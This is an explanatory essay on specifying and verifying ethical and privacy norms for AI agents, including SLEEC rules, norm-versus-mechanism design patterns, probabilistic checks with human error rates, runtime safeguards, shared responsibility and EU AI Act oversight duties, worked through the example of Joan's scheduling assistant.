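One way to state a value as a requirement is to write a rule for what the software must do in a particular situation. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe a language for such rules, known as SLEEC rules after the five kinds of concern. They designed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred its wording to programmers' usual "if-then-else". Under a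 SLEEC rule, *when* something happens, *then* the software must respond *within* a given time *unless* an exception applies, and exceptions can have their own exceptions.

In one example, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when it starts filming. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm would be antisocial. If the air is hotter than 35°C, neither duty applies, because the heat suggests a fire and the drone needs its camera. Because the rule is easy to read, a reader can spot its weakness. On a summer day above 35°C, the drone could film passers-by without warning them, even with no fire.

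Once the rules are in this form, software can search them for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that no design could always obey. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for help within two minutes. If the person falls but does not agree to a call, the robot must not call for help until several minutes have passed. If the alarm sounds just after a fall and the person has not agreed to a call, the robot can't obey both rules.

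A second tool, which checks the rules as a set, found a worse problem. An unconscious person can't consent to a call, so the robot would never call for help for the people who needed it most. The researchers limited the ban on calling without consent to people who respond when the robot speaks to them. They also shortened it to one minute so that it would end before the smoke alarm's deadline.

The first repair is clearly right, but the second leaves no rule to stop the robot from calling against the person's wishes after one minute. Keeping the longer ban and making an exception for smoke would have protected the person's choice better. In the description of the finished robot, a safeguard blocks the call unless the person agrees, except in cases such as a smoke alarm. This seems to bring back the original fault, because an unconscious person would again be left without help. The wording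 may just be loose, but a programmer who followed it would build that fault into the robot.

### A rule for Joan's assistant

Suppose the developers of Joan's assistant start with two rules. The first is for openness and the second for privacy:

1. When Tom asks why a time is impossible, then send the reason within 10 minutes.
2. When Tom asks and the reason involves Joan's partner, then do not send the reason within 7 days.

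A checker would report a conflict as soon as Tom asked about Wednesday, because of the clinic appointment. Shortening the ban to five minutes would remove the conflict for a single request, since the assistant could wait until the ban ended and then tell Tom about the clinic. The rules would then be consistent but useless, so the people who wrote them need to review each repair.

A better repair adds an exception to the first rule: *unless the reason involves Joan's partner, then send a general reason within 10 minutes*. The assistant can now say that Joan has a family commitment. But another conflict remains if Tom asks at 9:00 about Wednesday and at 9:30 about Friday. The first rule requires the assistant to explain Friday by 9:40, while the second still bans it from sending any reason. A person reading the rules could easily miss this conflict, because it depends on the order of the two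 questions.

The developers can fix it by treating Joan's own reasons and details about her partner as separate things to send, and banning only the details. But every ban in this language needs a time limit, so that a rule can't disable an action for good, and Joan's partner presumably wants the appointment to stay private on the eighth day too. For a permanent limit, it would be better to keep the details away from the part of the assistant that writes messages, and give that part only the word "busy".

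### Choosing between a norm and a mechanism

*Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) proposes a method for choosing between these two kinds of protection. It describes a sociotechnical system as a technical layer of mechanisms, which determine what the software allows, and a social layer of norms, which specify who is accountable to whom. The designer checks whether the two layers together meet the requirements and, if they don't, applies a standard change, called a pattern.

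Two of the patterns move a protection from one layer to the other. In one example, a hospital computer logs doctors out after 15 minutes of inactivity, which is so inconvenient that staff may start to share passwords. The "normify" pattern extends the limit to two hours and commits doctors to logging out when they leave. The "mechanize" pattern does the reverse. If doctors are supposed to clear a shared computer's stored data but may forget, a program does it for them, and a new norm forbids them to remove the program. A similar lapse in 2010, a failure to erase a photocopier's memory, exposed the records of more than 300,000 patients.

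Kafalı and colleagues assume that mechanisms generally cost more to build but that people are more likely to break a norm than a mechanism is to fail. Their example is a hospital that must protect patients' records but let doctors speak to families in a national emergency, when patients can't consent. One solution relies on norms and the other on software that blocks sharing without consent. As described, the software solution seems to fail the requirement to let doctors speak to families, because it has no exception for emergencies.

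To test the patterns, the researchers asked 32 graduate students in computer science to write specifications on paper, some with the patterns and some with only a basic definition of refinement. They report that the patterns helped participants who had little experience with modelling and norms. This is some evidence that people can learn the method, but not that using it would reduce breaches in hospitals.

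### Verification with a person in the model

A model checker is a program that checks every sequence of events a design allows for one that breaks a requirement. In the home-robot example, the design had the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help after five minutes, although the rule allowed only four.

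People are harder to check because they can break any rule. Desen's checker therefore leaves out sequences in which someone violates a norm, so a positive result means that the requirements hold if everybody follows the norms. This is useful for finding a set of norms that would fail even with full compliance, but it doesn't estimate how often private information will get out.

Developers can answer that question with a probabilistic model checker if they give it a rate for each human mistake. Suppose Joan's assistant drafts a message to Tom and she checks it before it goes out. The assistant mentions her partner's appointment in 2% of drafts. Joan misses 5% of these mentions when she is paying attention and 95% when she isn't. The chance that a message reveals the appointment is 2% multiplied by her overall miss rate.

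| Drafts Joan reads attentively | Mentions she misses | Messages that reveal the appointment | Chance of at least one in 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.10% | 10% |
| 90% | 14% | 0.28% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00% | 63% |
| None | 95% | 1.90% | 85% |

The agreed limit was 0.2% of messages. Joan can therefore miss at most 10% of the mentions, so she has to read more than 94% of drafts attentively. The design passes only in the first of the four rows, although the software is the same in all of them. The calculation is correct in every row, so checking it would not reveal that a developer had picked the wrong one. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX had the same weakness, because its hazard rating depended on how pilots would respond.

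Even a correct average can give the wrong disclosure rate. Suppose Joan reads 90% of drafts attentively, but the assistant makes all its mistakes in the other 10%, perhaps because complicated requests pile up late in the day. The disclosure rate is then 1.9% rather than 0.28%. The model has to represent when people get tired and when the software is likely to fail, as well as how often each happens.

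A trial with planted mistakes can test the assumption, but a short run of successes is weak evidence. If Joan caught all 20 planted mentions, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). She would have to catch 29 in a row to support a miss rate of 10% or less.

It may be easier to make the result depend less on Joan. If the component that writes messages receives only the word "busy" instead of the appointment, perhaps only 0.1% of drafts will reveal it, for example because an old email mentions the clinic. The design would then meet the 0.2% limit even if Joan approved every draft unread. The best use of a human error rate in verification seems to be to vary it across the whole plausible range and look for a design that meets the requirement at every value.

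### Checks while the system runs

Tests before release can't cover every situation, and Joan's wishes may change afterwards. Developers can turn SLEEC rules into safeguards that monitor a running agent and block forbidden actions. Calinescu and colleagues point out that developers can then revise a rule without retraining the whole agent, but they say it is still an unsolved problem how to let the rules change while keeping the guarantees that engineers established earlier. If Joan lets the assistant mention family events to close friends, for example, someone has to check the new exception against all the old rules.

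Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that designers should leave some ethical choices open until the system is running. They separate hard ethics, meaning fixed limits such as laws and safety rules, from soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must always obey aviation rules, but how much it may disturb wildlife to get better data could depend on the season and the views of local people. Designers would specify how the drone learns these preferences, revises them and negotiates when they conflict.

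The distinction is sensible, and it matches the advice to rule out forbidden options before comparing the rest. But the paper is a research agenda with no experiment. Negotiation also needs someone to represent each person affected, so a drone can't negotiate with a walker who doesn't know it is there.

Another approach is to arrange the agents so that some failures are less likely in the first place. Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, propose three arrangements:

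| Value | Arrangement | What could still go wrong for Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Separate agents hold each kind of data and send a coordinator only the minimum it needs | "Busy" at the same hour every week may be enough for Tom to guess the reason |
| Pluralism | Agents with different positions debate as equals, and the user decides if they can't agree | Joan is the user, so she would settle a disagreement between herself and her partner |
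| Fairness | Specialised guard agents inspect a plan for bias before any agent acts on it | The program that picks the guards may not pick the right one |

The argument for building protection into the system's structure is strongest for privacy, because a filter on the final message may not remove every trace of a private fact that an agent has already used in its reasoning. The guard agents are less dependable than structural protection because they have to recognise a problem, and they pass the cases they can't fix to a human reviewer, whose attention is also limited.

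Pesare and colleagues describe their work as a vision paper and illustrate the arrangements with scenarios, such as a recommendation for treating high blood pressure. They don't measure how much information leaks or how many biased plans the guards stop. A fair test would compare the same agents in different arrangements. It would also measure the harm from withholding information, since a medical agent without access to a person's finances may recommend a treatment they can't afford.

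### Who must act and who must answer

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure something, such as that an appointment stays private. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for what happened. Good design connects the two, so that the people who have to answer for a result had both the duty and the means to prevent it.

Divband Soorati and colleagues describe two formal tests of responsibility for an event. Under the counterfactual test, someone is responsible if they could have prevented the event. Under the "seeing to it" test, they are responsible if their action guaranteed it. Suppose the assistant mentions the clinic in a draft, Joan approves the draft, and Tom reads it. Joan could have prevented this by rejecting the draft, the developer by withholding the entry, and perhaps Joan's employer by sending her fewer requests. Under the second test, only Joan is responsible,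 because only her approval guaranteed that the message would go out.

A test based on the last decisive act will therefore tend to place blame on whoever gives the final approval. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little real control over an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Approval buttons make it easy to shift blame in this way. Of the accountability files that Gao and colleagues studied closely, 60% required the agent to get human approval before acting, but only 16% included a request for a person to review its output.

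The counterfactual test can also be too harsh if it ignores what a person knew. Divband Soorati and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. The traveller can take the road to prosperity but doesn't know which one it is. Similarly, if Joan's screen showed the proposed time but hid the text of the message, she could have pressed "reject" but had no reason to.

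A fairer division would follow what each party could know and control:

| Party | Must see to | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withholding data the agent doesn't need, and testing how many mistakes users catch | Relying on a level of attention that nobody tested |
| Employer | Giving staff enough time to check what they approve | Mistakes that follow from an impossible workload |
| Joan | Choosing which calendars the assistant can read, and reading what it shows her | Approving a mention that she could plainly see |

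This seems to conflict with the idea that the principal answers for the agent. Under an old legal principle, whoever acts through another acts themselves. This helps Joan's partner, who knows whom to ask. If responsibility were divided among a developer, an employer and several agents, each could blame the others. Pesare and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes hard to trace when many agents produce a result together.

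The conflict mostly disappears if a person can answer for something without being to blame for it. Joan connected the shared calendar, so she owes her partner an explanation and should help to put things right, whatever the cause. She can then hold the developer to account for a screen that hid the message. This works only if the system records what each person saw and could do at the time, because a log entry with only "approved by Joan" would make her look to blame in every case.

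### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

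- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

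As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. An amending regulation this year postponed the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay did not change the substance of the oversight duty. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2, 2026, which matters if Joan's assistant writes to Tom directly.

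An assistant that only arranges meetings is probably not high-risk. That could change if Joan's employer used it to evaluate her performance or to allocate work based on her behaviour, because the Act lists both uses.

Some critics think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to its demands on high-risk systems and argues that the delay merely bought time. The requirements for human oversight, though, seem too loose in one respect. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to notice problems and stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum for how many mistakes they must catch. Participants in the coding experiment missed most of the hidden errors despite a warning. A provider could meet the wording with a clear display, a warning and a stop button without finding out whether the overseer would press the button in time.
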